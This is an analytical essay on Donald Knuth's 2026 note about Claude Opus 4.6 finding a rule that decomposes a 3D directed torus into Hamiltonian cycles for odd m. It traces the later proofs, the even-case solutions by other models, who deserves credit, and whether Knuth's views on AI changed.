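Every line contains i, j and k once each, so no two of the three cycles use the same arc. As in exploration 30, the choice depends on j in layer 0 and on i in all the others. For larger m, the same rule applies to layers 1 to m − 2, and the last layer has a separate one.

In the 2 March revision of Knuth's note, two lines of his C program lack a closing bracket. On 6 March, the appendix still had m + 1 instead of m − 1 in the rule for the second cycle, but Knuth had corrected this by 16 March. Neither misprint affects Claude's construction.

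The first cycle is short enough to follow by hand for m = 3, where the layers are 0, 1 and 2. Knuth starts at 022, because the route has just entered the part of the graph where i = 0:

| Vertex | s | Instruction | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 022 | 1 | i is not 2, so raise j | 002 |
| 002 | 2 | i is 0, so raise k | 000 |
| 000 | 0 | j is not 2, so raise k | 001 |
| 001 | 1 | i is not 2, so raise j | 011 |
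| 011 | 2 | i is 0, so raise k | 012 |
| 012 | 0 | j is not 2, so raise k | 010 |
| 010 | 1 | i is not 2, so raise j | 020 |
| 020 | 2 | i is 0, so raise k | 021 |
| 021 | 0 | j is 2, so raise i | 121 |

The route has now visited all nine vertices with i = 0, and it moves on to i = 1. There it visits 121, 101, 111, 112, 122, 102, 100, 110 and 120, again all nine. Vertex 120 is in layer 0 and has j = 2, so i increases again. The route then visits 220, 221, 201, 202, 200, 210, 211, 212 and 222. From 222, the same instruction takes i from 2 back to 0, which returns the route to its starting vertex, 022, after it has visited each of the 27 vertices once.

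The other two cycles pass the same test, and a computer can do the counting for larger m. Counting case by case can't cover every odd m, so Knuth still had to write a proof.

### What Stappers did

Stappers already knew this kind of problem well. In the 4 December 2025 draft of the chapter, *Hamiltonian Paths and Cycles*, Knuth (2025) thanks him for detailed comments and credits him and Nikolai Beluhov with the solution to an exercise about knight's tours that always move counterclockwise around a chessboard. Their method joins many separate loops into one, which is also the difficulty in the grid problem. In the preface, Knuth also lists unsolved questions, some of them in the answers to exercises, and asks readers to write in if they can solve any. Anyone who improves on a solution can hope for "immortal glory", meaning a mention in the book.

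Choosing the grid problem for Claude was an important contribution, because a general rule very probably existed and a short program could check any proposal. Many open problems have neither advantage. Knuth doesn't mention Stappers giving Claude any of his own solutions.

Stappers also told Claude to update a log, plan.md, after every test program, "before doing anything else" and with "No exceptions". After a restart, a model has no memory of its earlier work except what it can read in such files. Stappers still had to remind Claude about the log after every two or three programs. He restarted Claude several times after random errors, losing some of the earlier search results.

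Claude had tried five values of m. When the program arrived, Stappers tested it for all fifty odd values from 3 to 101, the largest with 1,030,301 vertices. He wrote to Knuth only after these tests.

Some readers thought the note gave Claude too much credit. In a social media post from 6 March, ayushnix (2026) objected to treating Knuth's name as an endorsement when he apparently hadn't used Claude himself and his friend had needed to nudge it repeatedly. Both points are fair. The post also suggests that the nudges steered Claude "in the correct direction", which Knuth's account doesn't support for the odd case. He calls Stappers's part "guidance/coaching", but the only instructions he describes are about keeping the log. Such a short note could have left out a mathematical hint, and Stappers's messages would show whether he gave one.

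Claude generalised the construction itself. Its program from exploration 31 takes m as an input and works for every odd value, as Knuth then proved. In a Hacker News discussion of Knuth's note, the commenter konne88 wrongly claimed that Claude had only generated example solutions, which Knuth then generalised by hand. Claude did produce examples in explorations 18 to 24, before it found the general program.

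A single session is enough to establish that the model could get from the statement of this problem to a correct general rule, with a person keeping it running. The rule is public and anyone can check it, so this conclusion depends little on how carefully the session was reported. One session doesn't establish Claude's success rate, however. Knuth reports no second run on the odd case, and Stappers would have had little reason to tell him about this one if Claude had stopped after exploration 25, before it found the rule. The problem also has more correct answers than it appears to, since Knuth later found hundreds of other rules of the same type that work for all odd m.

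The evidence for how Claude found the construction is weaker. Knuth kept revising the note, and *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (2026) cites a version from 14 April, but his account of the session is the same in the revisions of 2, 6 and 16 March. He identifies only 15 of the 31 explorations by number or position. He quotes mostly from summaries that Claude wrote after each run, which record what it tried better than why. In exploration 30, the most interesting step, Claude returned to an old solution, but Knuth quotes nothing that explains why.

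### The even case

Claude's rule fails on the first cycle for m = 4. Starting from 000, the cycle goes through 001, 011, 021, 022, 023, 033 and 003 and returns to 000 after eight steps, leaving 56 of the 64 vertices unvisited. This happens because, while i = 0, k goes up by 2 between one visit to layer 0 and the next. Steps of 2 reach every value of k when m is odd (for m = 3, the order is 0, 2, 1), but only half of them when m is even.

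Stappers asked Claude to continue with the even values as soon as it had solved the odd ones. After a while it seemed to get stuck. Stappers told Knuth that in the end "it was not even able to write and run explore programs ...". He found this "very weird" and stopped the search. Neither man gives a cause. The length of the session may have been to blame, since a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and often gets worse as it approaches that limit.

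Stappers tried again on 2 March, for about four hours. This time Claude kept working and made some progress. Its final program set up part of a construction in layers, similar to the one for odd m, and then ran a search to repair what didn't fit. But Claude spent much of the later part making the search faster instead of looking for a rule. Stappers then suggested CP-SAT, a solver from Google's free OR-Tools software, which has a built-in constraint that requires chosen arcs to form a single circuit. It found solutions within seconds. This is the only technical hint from Stappers that Knuth records. It produced faster answers for individual values of m, but Stappers could already find such answers before he involved Claude.

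The even case is harder for mathematical reasons too, and Park proves that one natural method can't work there. The method starts with the obvious division, in which each cycle raises only one coordinate. It then exchanges arcs between two cycles along a closed chain, chosen so that each cycle still has one arc into and one arc out of every vertex. For odd m, five such exchanges are enough to reach a solution. For even m, the starting division has 3m² loops of length m, so it has an even number of even-length loops. A solution has three loops of length m³, which is an odd number of even-length loops. Each exchange changes the number of even-length loops by an even amount, so no number of exchanges can produce a solution.

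Nothing in Knuth's account suggests that Claude was using this method, so Park's argument doesn't explain why Claude failed. But it does mean that even values of m need a different approach from the one Park's proof uses for odd values. By 4 March, two days after Claude's second attempt, Knuth's friend Ho Boon Suan had a program for even m from 8 upwards, generated by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

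## Proofs and computer checks: who solved what

Stappers tested 50 odd values of m, which left infinitely many unchecked. Knuth thought it was reasonable for Stappers to conclude that Claude's rule always works, but patterns in this problem can hold for small values of m and then fail. Knuth later counted 1,012 cycles for m = 3 that extend in a natural way to m = 5, and 16 of them fail at m = 7. After 50 successes, a first failure at m = 103 is unlikely, but the tests can't rule it out. Showing that the rule works for every odd m requires a proof.

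### Knuth's proof

Knuth begins with the first cycle and groups the vertices by their first coordinate, i. The cycle raises i only at a vertex in layer 0 where j = m − 1. Since i, j and the layer together determine k, each value of i has exactly one such vertex. The m² vertices that share a value of i therefore form a block with a single exit. If the cycle visits every vertex in each block before leaving it, it visits all m³ vertices.

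In the block i = 0, k increases in steps of 2, which made the rule fail for m = 4, but for odd m these steps reach every value. For m = 5, the route enters the block at 042, and its visits to layer 0 have k = 3, 0, 2, 4 and 1, in that order. The last of these vertices is the exit, and by then the route has made five trips of five steps, or 25 steps. It can't have visited any vertex twice, because the instruction at a vertex never changes, so returning to an earlier vertex would trap the route in a loop. The 25 steps have therefore covered all 25 vertices of the block.

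In the blocks from i = 1 to m − 2, the route raises k once per trip and j the rest of the time, so j goes down by 1 between successive visits to layer 0. In the last block, j goes up by 1 instead. Steps of 1 reach every value of j whether m is odd or even, so the first cycle requires m to be odd only in the block i = 0.

Knuth covers the second and third cycles more briefly in an appendix, and both again depend on steps of 2. His revision of 2 March already contains the whole proof, three days after he heard the news.

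### One of 760

Knuth then asked how many other rules of this kind exist. He calls a decomposition "Claude-like" if the coordinate each cycle raises at a vertex depends only on whether i, j and s are each 0, m − 1 or something in between. For m = 3 there is only one value in between, so any solution for m = 3 can be used as a rule for larger m. For example, the vertex 301 for m = 5 has i in between, j equal to 0 and s equal to 4, which is m − 1. The matching vertex for m = 3 is 101, so the enlarged cycle raises the same coordinate at 301 that the original cycle raises at 101.

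Many cycles are no longer Hamiltonian after the enlargement. One of Knuth's examples visits all 27 vertices for m = 3, but its enlarged version for m = 5 closes after 75 steps and misses the other 50 vertices. Knuth calls a cycle "generalizable" if its enlarged version is Hamiltonian for every odd m.

There are 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles for m = 3. Of these, 1,012 also work for m = 5, and 996 work for both m = 5 and m = 7. Knuth states that these 996 work for every odd m, but his note omits the argument. A decomposition needs three cycles that together use each of the 81 arcs exactly once, and there are 4,554 ways to choose them. In 760 of these, all three cycles are among the 996. So exactly 760 Claude-like decompositions, including the one Claude found, are valid for all odd m.

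Someone who picked one of the 4,554 solutions for m = 3 at random and enlarged it in this way would have had about a one-in-six chance of solving the problem for all odd m. Knuth had a solution for m = 3 before Stappers turned to Claude, but he doesn't mention whether it was among the 760. The hard part was thinking of this method, which Claude did by noticing how few coordinates mattered in one of its search results.

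Knuth looked at several of the other 759 and found none that he thought nicer. An anonymous correspondent who signs as "Exocija" found a better one. In Exocija's rule, the first cycle raises i, the second raises j and the third raises k in every layer except the first and the last. This obvious division gives only short loops on its own, but changes in layers 0 and m − 1, where the choice depends on j alone, are enough to join them. Exocija told Knuth on 6 March that the proof had come from pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Knuth found the rule at number 369 on his own list and remarked that he would have discovered it himself if he had taken the time to look at all 760.

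### The Lean check

By 4 March Kim Morrison, from the Lean community, had put a formal version of Knuth's proof online. Knuth heard about it from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard and was glad, "because I've been getting more errorprone lately".

Readers of a Lean proof still need to check that the theorem is stated as intended, but this is much less work than checking the argument. Morrison's version proves that Claude's construction is correct, so it covers only odd m. Knuth mentions no such check of the number 760, which depends on the unprinted argument about the 996 cycles.

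The check makes the odd case independent of anyone's trust in Claude, in Stappers's tests or in an 88-year-old's care with algebra.

### The even case

Knuth's revision of 2 March left the even case open. The program from Stappers's second session with Claude that day has to run a new search for each m, so it isn't a general construction.

The GPT-5.3-Codex program that Ho Boon Suan reported from Singapore on 4 March needs no such search. Ho had tested it for every even m from 8 to 200 and for some random even values between 400 and 2000. Knuth noted with a "Wow" that the graph for m = 2000 has 8 billion vertices. Ho thought a proof by hand looked "far more chaotic" than in the odd case because the pattern was much more complex. The even case now had a rule that had passed all its tests but had no proof, as the odd case did when Stappers handed it over.

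This time a model wrote the proof as well. Ho gave the newly released GPT-5.4 Pro a link to Knuth's note and asked it to prove rigorously that the program works for every even m ≥ 8, explain why it works, and look for simpler constructions. It produced a 14-page paper, dated 6 March, with GPT-5.4 Pro as the only named author. Ho said he hadn't had to edit the paper at all, and Knuth called it "apparently flawless".

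*A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude's Cycles* uses Claude's layers to explain the apparent chaos. Ho's rule is trivial in every layer except the last two, which act as a "splice gadget" that joins the obvious short loops into three long cycles. Exocija's rule for odd m also changes only two layers.

GPT-5.4 Pro proved that GPT-5.3-Codex's construction works for m = 8 and above. For m = 4 and m = 6, Stappers's earlier computer solutions are enough, since a single value of m needs no general proof. These results and the 1982 proof that m = 2 is impossible settled the problem for every m, a week after Knuth heard of Claude's solution.

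The entry for Knuth's problem in Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's library of problems stated in Lean, still lists the even case as open, although it has been solved. The wording probably comes from Knuth's note. In the revision of 16 March, he left the sentence "This decomposition problem remains open for even values of m" in the main text and put the solution in a postscript.

### The simpler even rules

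Knuth ends his postscript with the work of Keston Aquino-Michaels, who had GPT and Claude work on the problem as two agents that shared their data. They produced another rule for odd m and a rule for even m that Knuth found elegant and considerably simpler than Ho's. Aquino-Michaels also found a 2025 paper by Darijani, Miraftab and Morris that Knuth had missed. It deals with routes that visit every vertex without returning to the start, and it doesn't solve Knuth's problem.

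Knuth writes that this work brought the studies "to a fitting conclusion", but the elegant even rule was not the one with the proof. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) report in *Stellar Colosseum* that Aquino-Michaels had verified it by computer only up to m = 2000 and that a proof for all even m was still missing. Their paper describes a system, built at Google Research, in which many runs of a Gemini model propose, attack and repair parts of a long argument. The system wrote a 46-page proof draft for Aquino-Michaels's rule and a 75-page draft for a second simple rule that Google researchers had introduced in a separate note.

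The simpler rules came with longer proofs, though page counts from different systems are a rough measure. Lin and colleagues give a plausible reason for the length. The rules are short, but they contain several exceptional cases at the boundaries, and a proof has to account for how these interact for every even m. Lin and colleagues call both documents drafts and don't report a Lean check of either. The drafts concern particular rules, and other work had already proved that decompositions exist for even m.

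### One proof for all m, and more dimensions

Part of that work came from Sanghyun Park of Yonsei University, who wrote in March 2026 that Knuth's note had appeared while the manuscript was in preparation. Park proves the result for every m from 3 upwards, odd and even, and has formalised the construction in Lean 4. The even case therefore also has a computer-checked solution, but the check does not cover Ho's rule.

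Park compares the cycles to an odometer with two dials of m positions each. Every return to layer 0 moves the first dial by one, and the second dial moves only when the first completes a turn. The odometer shows all m² readings before it repeats any, so the route visits every vertex of layer 0. For odd m, all three of Park's cycles behave exactly like this once the coordinates are relabelled. For even m, Park changes the directions in the three lowest layers and gets odometers with a limited number of faults. Most of the work is showing that each still runs through all its readings. The general argument doesn't cover m = 4, which is too small, so Park gives an explicit solution for that case.

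The problem extends naturally to d dimensions, where d arcs leave every vertex and the task is to divide all the arcs among d Hamiltonian cycles. In April, Park (2026) solved the five-dimensional case for odd m in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 5-torus for odd modulus*. In May, Park (2026) did the same for seven dimensions in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 7-torus at odd modulus via root-flat certificates*. The general method for seven dimensions doesn't work for m = 3 or m = 5, so Lean checks a finite table for each. Both results have Lean versions.

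The September version of *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* covers every dimension d from 2 upwards and every m from 3 upwards. Park starts with a single ring of m points and d parallel arcs from each point to the next, which divides immediately into d cycles. He then repeatedly splits one direction into two until each of the d arcs at a vertex has its own direction. Every split multiplies the number of vertices by m, and each cycle has to stay in one piece. Whether it does depends on a total Park calculates along the cycle, which acts as a step size around a ring of m places.

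For odd m, Park can make every total 1 or 2, forwards or backwards. Steps of that size reach all the places, a fact Knuth's proof also needed. For even m, a total of 2 would split the cycle in two, so every total has to be odd, which isn't always possible directly. In odd dimensions from 7 upwards, Park allows one extra cycle and removes it at the end. Dimensions 3 and 5 have their own constructions.

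The theorem can't include m = 2 in every dimension, because in three dimensions the graph for m = 2 has only twelve Hamiltonian cycles, and any three of them include two that share an arc. The sides also have to be equal, since a 3 × 4 grid of this kind has no Hamiltonian cycle.

### Who gets the credit

| Date | Who | Contribution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Aubert and Schneider | No solution exists for m = 2 | Proof |
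| Before the session | Knuth | The question, and a solution for m = 3 | Direct check |
| Before the session | Stappers | Separate solutions for m = 4 to 16 | Direct check |
| By 27 February 2026 | Stappers with Claude Opus 4.6 | A rule for odd m | Tests up to m = 101 |
| By 2 March | Knuth | Proof of Claude's rule, and the count of 760 | Lean check of the proof |
| 2 March | Stappers with Claude Opus 4.6 | Partial program for even m | Solutions for single values only |
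| By 4 March | Morrison | Lean version of Knuth's proof | Lean |
| 4 March | Ho with GPT-5.3-Codex | A rule for even m from 8 | Tests up to m = 2000 |
| 6 March | Ho with GPT-5.4 Pro | Proof of that rule | 14-page proof |
| 6 March | Exocija with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A simpler rule for odd m | Proof, and number 369 on Knuth's list |
| March | Aquino-Michaels with GPT and Claude | Another odd rule and a simpler even rule | For the even rule, tests up to m = 2000 |
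| March | Park | Rules for every m from 3 | Proof and Lean |
| By September | Google researchers with Gemini | A second simple even rule | Proof drafts for both simple even rules |
| September | Park | Every dimension, every m from 3 | Proof |

"Claude solved Knuth's conjecture" overstates the results in the table, though it fairly summarizes Knuth's opening lines, in which he writes that Claude had solved an open problem and refers to "my conjecture". The problem asks about all m above 2, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed twice on the even values. For odd m, it found a rule that is correct in every case, but it had tested only five values and had proved nothing about the rest. OpenAI's models supplied both the rule and the proof for even m. The earlier work gave them some help, because Ho's request for a proof linked to Knuth's note, which sets out the layers and a complete argument for odd m.

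The dates count against the opposite claim, that the humans did the real work. Knuth had worked on the problem for several weeks and Stappers had solved thirteen cases by computer, but neither had a general construction. Once Knuth had Claude's, he needed at most three days to prove that it worked and to count all the others like it.

Claude was not alone in solving the odd case, since Park independently found different rules at about the same time. Humans also contributed substantially to Claude's solution. Knuth asked the question, Stappers's solutions gave good reason to expect a general answer, and without Knuth's proof the rule would have remained a program that had done well in tests. Humans contributed least to the even case, where Ho ran the tests and wrote a short prompt, and the models did the mathematics.

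## What Knuth's statement says and how far it is a reversal

Knuth dated his note one day after he heard from Stappers. The even case was still open, and no model had yet written a proof for any part of the problem. He based his remark about revising his opinions on a rule for odd m, which Stappers had tested up to m = 101, and an account of how Claude had found it. He did not change the remark when stronger results arrived the following week.

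### The opening paragraph

Knuth's note opens with "Shock! Shock!" and expresses joy two sentences later. Mindplex's *AI math shocks Donald Knuth with joy* (2026) mentions both in its headline. The exclamation marks are weak evidence of how shaken Knuth was, because he writes this way about many things. In 2023 he responded to ChatGPT's attempt at a sonnet with "whoa!", and the note also has a "hooray!", a "Wow" and an "Oops". The calmer line on his news page, that "AI" had greatly surprised him for the first time, is better evidence. Mindplex quoted that line on 5 March, so he posted it within a week of hearing the news.

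"For the first time" is a little hard to reconcile with Knuth's 2023 letter, in which he called some of ChatGPT's answers astonishing and GPT-4's line of code "amazing". But he had also told Wolfram that he only wanted to see the form of the answers, "not to resolve real questions", so a chatbot could impress him then with its writing but could hardly have surprised him with a solution. The grid problem was a real question that he had spent weeks trying to answer.

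Knuth softens the sentence about his opinions with "It seems that", but "have to" suggests that the evidence leaves him no choice. He doesn't say which opinions he has in mind or offer new ones. Judging from the 2023 letter, he most likely means his guess that machines were perhaps 0.01% intelligent and his description of the research as a study of "how to fake it", and Claude's session is evidence against both. "One of these days" gives no date, and people often use the phrase for jobs they have no plan to start. It may also be a joke at his own expense, since his Volume 5 is still "in preparation".

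Knuth probably put quotation marks around "generative AI" because he was borrowing a term he wouldn't have chosen, though they could be read as a sneer. He didn't use the phrase in 2023, when he wrote about "chatGPT" and once, without quotation marks, about training "an AI". In the additions to the note he writes "LLM" twice, also without quotation marks, so his reservation seems to be about the label.

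Knuth's own label for what Claude did is "automatic deduction and creative problem solving". Automatic deduction, in which a program derives conclusions by logical steps, is an old aim of computer science. It only partly describes the odd case. Claude did rule out a whole family of repairs in exploration 29, and Knuth credits it with finding its rule "by deducing where to look", but Knuth supplied the proof that the rule works. Rosendahl (2026), in *From the president*, mistakenly tells the members of the TeX Users Group that a language model "was able to prove a conjecture" of Knuth's. One commenter on Hacker News, versteegen, pointed out that Stappers apparently never asked Claude for a proof, because he moved it straight on to the even values. Nobody knows whether Claude would have found one. "Creative problem solving" is the stronger claim, and Knuth wrote nothing nearly as favorable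 about ChatGPT's reasoning in 2023.

### Claude Shannon and "Over And Out"

After describing the restarts, the reminders and the failure on even values, Knuth ends the main text with praise. He still calls the session "definitely an impressive success story" overall. He thinks Claude Shannon's spirit is "probably proud" to have his name associated with such advances, and he finishes with "Hats off to Claude!"

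Shannon was the American mathematician who founded information theory in 1948. In the same work he produced imitation English by choosing each letter or word according to how often it follows the ones before it, an early forerunner of today's language models. Knuth was thinking of this kind of program in 2023 when he said ChatGPT was definitely not like a Markov model that always picks the most predictable continuation. His tribute makes sense whether or not Anthropic named its model after Shannon, and "hats off" could be meant for either Claude. Knuth is joking warmly, not claiming anything more about what the model can do.

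For the first week, the note's main text ended with the tribute. In the revision of 2 March, which has five pages and three references, only an appendix of proofs follows it. Knuth added his farewell only after Willison had quoted the note and Hacker News users had argued about it.

The revision of 6 March has six pages and twelve references. Knuth added two postscripts, a part headed "Breaking news" on the even case, and a closing part headed "Over And Out". He now praises OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, and calls the record of GPT-5.4 Pro's work on the even proof "fascinating". In the report by Aquino-Michaels, who had used GPT and Claude together, Knuth most liked the analysis of how the collaboration worked. He saw in it "potentially significant implications for how new problems can be tackled and resolved". This hedged remark is the closest the note comes to a general opinion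 about the future of such systems.

In "Over And Out", Knuth then asks readers not to send him further thoughts on these topics. He says he "absolutely must" get back to his chapter, whose stories he is "much more qualified to write than stories about LLMs". In the Hacker News post *Knuth Claude's Cycles note update*, fs123 announced the new version as a spectacular development and told readers to look at "Over And Out" too.

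The farewell resembles the postscript of 2023, in which Knuth asked Wolfram to reply only about binomial coefficients. In both years he gave the subject some days of close attention, enjoyed it and then asked to hear no more about it. The one real difference is that in 2023 he hoped Wolfram would also leave such research to others, while in 2026 he writes, "Please work with like-minded researchers as much as you can", provided that they keep him out of the loop. "The topics considered here" include the mathematics, so he isn't only encouraging people to use language models. But the request comes directly after his praise for people who had used them, and he no longer advises anyone to stay away from the subject.

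Later changes were small. By 16 March, Knuth had changed "much more qualified" to "much better qualified", replaced one contributor's name with a pseudonym and corrected some misprints. *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* dates the note 14 April in its bibliography, so he was still revising it more than five weeks after signing off. In the March revisions he left the opening paragraph unchanged. It still said that he would revise his opinions "one of these days", although two models had by then found and proved a rule for the even case.

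### Four separate questions

Someone can change their mind about "generative AI" in several ways, and it isn't clear from Knuth's sentence which he means. The table shows his 2023 letter alongside the note.

| Question | April 2023 | The note, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the models do? | Marvellous prose, but one answer shows "surface-only understanding of buzzwords" | A "quite admirable" plan of attack and a "dramatic advance" | Clearly higher opinion |
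| Is their output reliable without checking? | A confident tone lends credibility to "made-up nonsense" | "Of course, a rigorous proof was still needed" | None in principle |
| Does he want to use them? | "Emphatically not for me" | He "absolutely must get back" to his chapter | None stated |
| Are their social effects good? | Gary Marcus "brilliantly" describes the "terrifying consequences" | "We are living in very interesting times indeed" | No position stated |

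The change in the first row is smaller than it looks, because Knuth called the models "impressive" in both years. He mostly meant the writing in 2023, but the plan, the steps and the result in 2026. He also described both systems in human terms. His letter said that ChatGPT had "understood" and "misunderstood" things, so the "new thinking cap" that Claude puts on in the note doesn't indicate a new theory of machine minds.

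Knuth held Claude's rule to the same standard of reliability as his own work. Fifty successful tests weren't enough for him, and he welcomed Kim Morrison's computer check of his own proof.

Knuth was a little more relaxed about the even case. GPT-5.4 Pro's 14-page proof is dated 6 March, as is the revision in which he announces that the even values are "no longer in doubt". He doesn't mention a computer check or a second reader. Either he worked through the proof within the day or he relied partly on Ho's tests and on how the paper looked. His phrase "apparently flawless" suggests that he didn't check it line by line. He had also used "apparently" in 2023, when he called ChatGPT's answer about Churchill "apparently well accomplished yet fake", but this time he doesn't go on to withdraw the praise.

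That is a small step towards trust, limited to mathematics, where a reader can check a proof from the page alone. We therefore can't tell from the note whether Knuth would now believe a chatbot about a novel or a wartime letter.

Knuth writes that Stappers had "the gumption" to put the question to Claude, which implies that Knuth hadn't tried it himself. The note therefore supports what the user alexmu wrote in reply to Kadin2048 (2026), who had mentioned "breathless articles" about Knuth's use of LLM systems. Alexmu wrote that Knuth wasn't using them and that someone else had used Claude on a problem Knuth had posed.

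Knuth's only comment on society in the note is the phrase "very interesting times". The phrase can be ominous, because it recalls a supposed old curse, but his tone here is cheerful. Even so, one short sentence can't replace what he had said about invented scandals and terrifying consequences. On Hacker News, adolfont assumed that Knuth's old criticism had been that the models "can't do that", and thought this had always been a mistaken line of criticism. adolfont then asked whether the models' success made any difference to the other problems with LLMs, and answered, "Not for me". The question is a good one, but the assumption is only half right, because much of the 2023 letter is about convincing falsehoods reaching millions of people. A correct rule for routes through a grid doesn't address that worry.

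### Was he converted?

Many readers thought a famous sceptic had changed sides. logdew's *Claude Opus 4.6 Solved a 30-Year Problem* (2026) has the subtitle "The Day Donald Knuth Changed His Mind About AI". On Hacker News, zoogeny recalled that Knuth had been "dismissive" in 2023 and credited him with updating on new evidence. civodul evidently took the note for a conversion too, but was dismayed. In *Knuth and the downward spiral*, civodul links to the note and asks whether anyone knows "a good farming 101 tutorial".

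There is a good case for this view, because Knuth probably meant it when he wrote "have to." He had put his doubts in writing and left them online. He knew the problem better than almost anyone, had failed to solve it himself, and gained nothing by admitting that a program had succeeded.

But the contrast depends on exaggerating Knuth's earlier hostility and the size of the new result. The twenty questions in 2023 went to a weaker model than GPT-4, which contributed only the one answer Knuth called "amazing", but zoogeny thought the exchange was about GPT-4. logdew says Knuth had spent decades on the problem, when he had spent several weeks, and refers to Knuth's self-described "unpublication" as an "official paper".

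The models had also changed, which explains much of the difference between Knuth's two accounts. cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai* compares ChatGPT's invented chapters with Claude's success, but these involve different systems almost three years apart. Willison tagged the opening paragraph "november-2025-inflection", treating it as a sign that the models had recently improved. Knuth described both results fairly, since ChatGPT did make up the contents of a novel and Claude did find a correct rule. He had no forecast to withdraw, because he never predicted in 2023 that later models would fail at mathematics.

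The sentence can also be read as courtesy, a half-joking promise from a man who was pleased with his friend's news and had no intention of writing an essay on AI. Rosendahl comes closest to this reading. He quotes nearly all of the opening paragraph but passes over the remark about opinions. He was most struck that Knuth had taken the time to write and revise six pages because he had learned something and wanted to share it. The phrases "It seems" and "one of these days" support this reading. So does the way Knuth presents the note, which he calls a "story" at the beginning and end and hopes readers have enjoyed.

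Knuth probably did mean that his opinions needed revising. He could have been polite by just thanking Stappers and printing the program, but he proved the rule, counted 759 others like it and put the term "Claude-like" into the statement of a theorem. His jokes don't mean that he isn't serious, either. The $2.56 reward is a joke about hexadecimal numbers, and he really paid it for decades. He left open when he would revise his opinions and how far he would go.

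Other readers thought Knuth had made too much of a small result. On Hacker News, konne88 called the introduction misleading because it reads as though Claude had solved the problem. Kadin2048 argued at the end of March that all of Claude's attempts were "a sort of brute force", which Stappers or Knuth could have done by hand, only more slowly. Kadin2048 also argued that recognising a valid solution took people of their calibre, and that asking the question was a creative act the machine couldn't perform.

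Some of Knuth's findings support the sceptics. He writes that Claude "happened to discover" one of hundreds of valid rules, and his count implies that about one in six solutions for m = 3 extends to every odd m. The problem was also new, and probably few people had tried it. But Stappers had already found thirteen solutions by computer search without finding a rule. Claude's useful step was to go back to an old search result and see the pattern in it. On Hacker News, rishabhaiover called this a sign of "undeniable intelligence", and jdub replied that it might be just "the ability to construct additional sentences influenced by prior ones". Both descriptions could be true of the same step, and neither affects whether the rule is correct.

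Kadin2048's point about recognition is weaker than the point about asking. Claude checked its routes by running its own programs, although an expert had to prove the general case. But Knuth asked the question, and nothing in the session shows that Claude could have come up with it.

Much of the quarrel with konne88 was about the word "solved". Three replies defended Knuth's usage. aoeusnth1 thought that Claude had made the breakthrough and the humans had cleaned up. bachmeier suggested that, for Knuth, the construction was the solution. iterance argued that the goal of research is insight and that a proof is the means of verifying it. Knuth's wording of the problem supports them, since he asked readers to "find a general decomposition" and didn't ask for a proof. By that standard, Claude solved the problem for odd m. But the opening paragraph doesn't mention the restriction to odd m, and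 readers of the first versions learned of it only further on. konne88 therefore had some reason to complain about the introduction, though not the reason given.

Knuth now has a much higher opinion of what the models can do, but "reversal" is too strong a word for the note as a whole. He still demanded proof, showed no wish to use the models and took back nothing he had said about their effects on society.

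### "Dramatic advance" and the rest of 2026

Later results in mathematics soon justified Knuth's phrase, which had looked generous for a rule that covered half of a problem a few weeks old. Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July. The conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s, says that almost any network has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. By September, Park had settled Knuth's own problem in every dimension with extensive help from AI, using GPT-6-Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra for the even values.

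The July proof was short and mostly combined methods people had already tried. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Howlett that he expects LLMs to find easy solutions to more "supposedly 'hard' problems". Knuth's problem was an early, small example. Its odd case had 760 simple rules that nobody had written down.

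## What Knuth said and did from March to December 2026

In March, Knuth asked readers not to keep him informed about generative AI. That spring, however, people working with language models brought him new results on two of his old questions, and he announced both on his news page. Other readers used such models to look for mistakes in his books, and by late November they had sent so many reports that he stopped reading new ones. On 3 December he gave a public lecture on what the new tools meant for his work.

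### The toughest of fifty problems

The older question goes back to Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who published a two-page paper in 1974 on machines that recover from faults without central control. Knuth recalls on his news page that Dijkstra once proudly told him this work might prove to be Dijkstra's most significant contribution to computer science.

The machines stand in a ring. Each stores a small number, its state, and can read only its own state and those of its neighbours. Exactly one machine at a time should have permission to act, and this permission should travel round the ring. After a fault, several machines may have permission at once, and the rules must bring the ring back to normal from any combination of states.

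In Dijkstra's simplest scheme, one special machine may act when its state equals that of the machine before it, and it then adds 1 to its state (going back to 0 after the highest). Every other machine may act when its state differs from that of the machine before it, and it then copies that state. Suppose three machines have the states 0, 1 and 2, and the first is the special one. The second and third may both act, although only one machine should be able to. If the second goes first, the states become 0, 0 and 2, and only the third may act. It copies the 0, the first machine then moves on to 1, and from there the machines take turns in order.

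Longer rings need more states in this scheme. In 1985, Knuth and the first-year graduate students in his problem-solving seminar at Stanford studied Dijkstra's methods closely to see whether fewer states would be enough. They learned quite a bit but didn't solve the problem. Knuth rates it the toughest of the about fifty problems he tackled with students in the years he taught the seminar.

In March 2026 Keston Aquino-Michaels, who had also found the elegant rule for the even case of the grid problem, found exact solutions for up to six processors. For up to ten, he improved the known lower and upper bounds. A lower bound comes from a proof that nothing smaller can work, and an upper bound comes from a design that works, so the answer is exact when the two are equal. Knuth doesn't give the values.

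Knuth credits this result to four things: SMT solvers, which are programs that determine whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once; Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean; "frontier LLMs as research agents"; and computer power that nobody could have imagined in 1985. He doesn't say which part of the work the LLMs did, and a solver on a fast machine can do a great deal with small cases by itself, so the result reveals less about language models than Claude's session did. He doesn't mention AI in his heading for the item. Within weeks of being shocked by Claude, he was listing LLMs alongside solvers and fast computers as research tools.

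### Three more surprises

Knuth headed the next item "And three more 'AI' surprises (May 2026)". The word "more" refers back to Claude's solution, which he had announced as the first time "AI" greatly surprised him. GPT-5.4 had found three improvements to an older note of his, with coaching from Filip Stappers and Tomas Rokicki, a programmer known for his work on Rubik's Cube.

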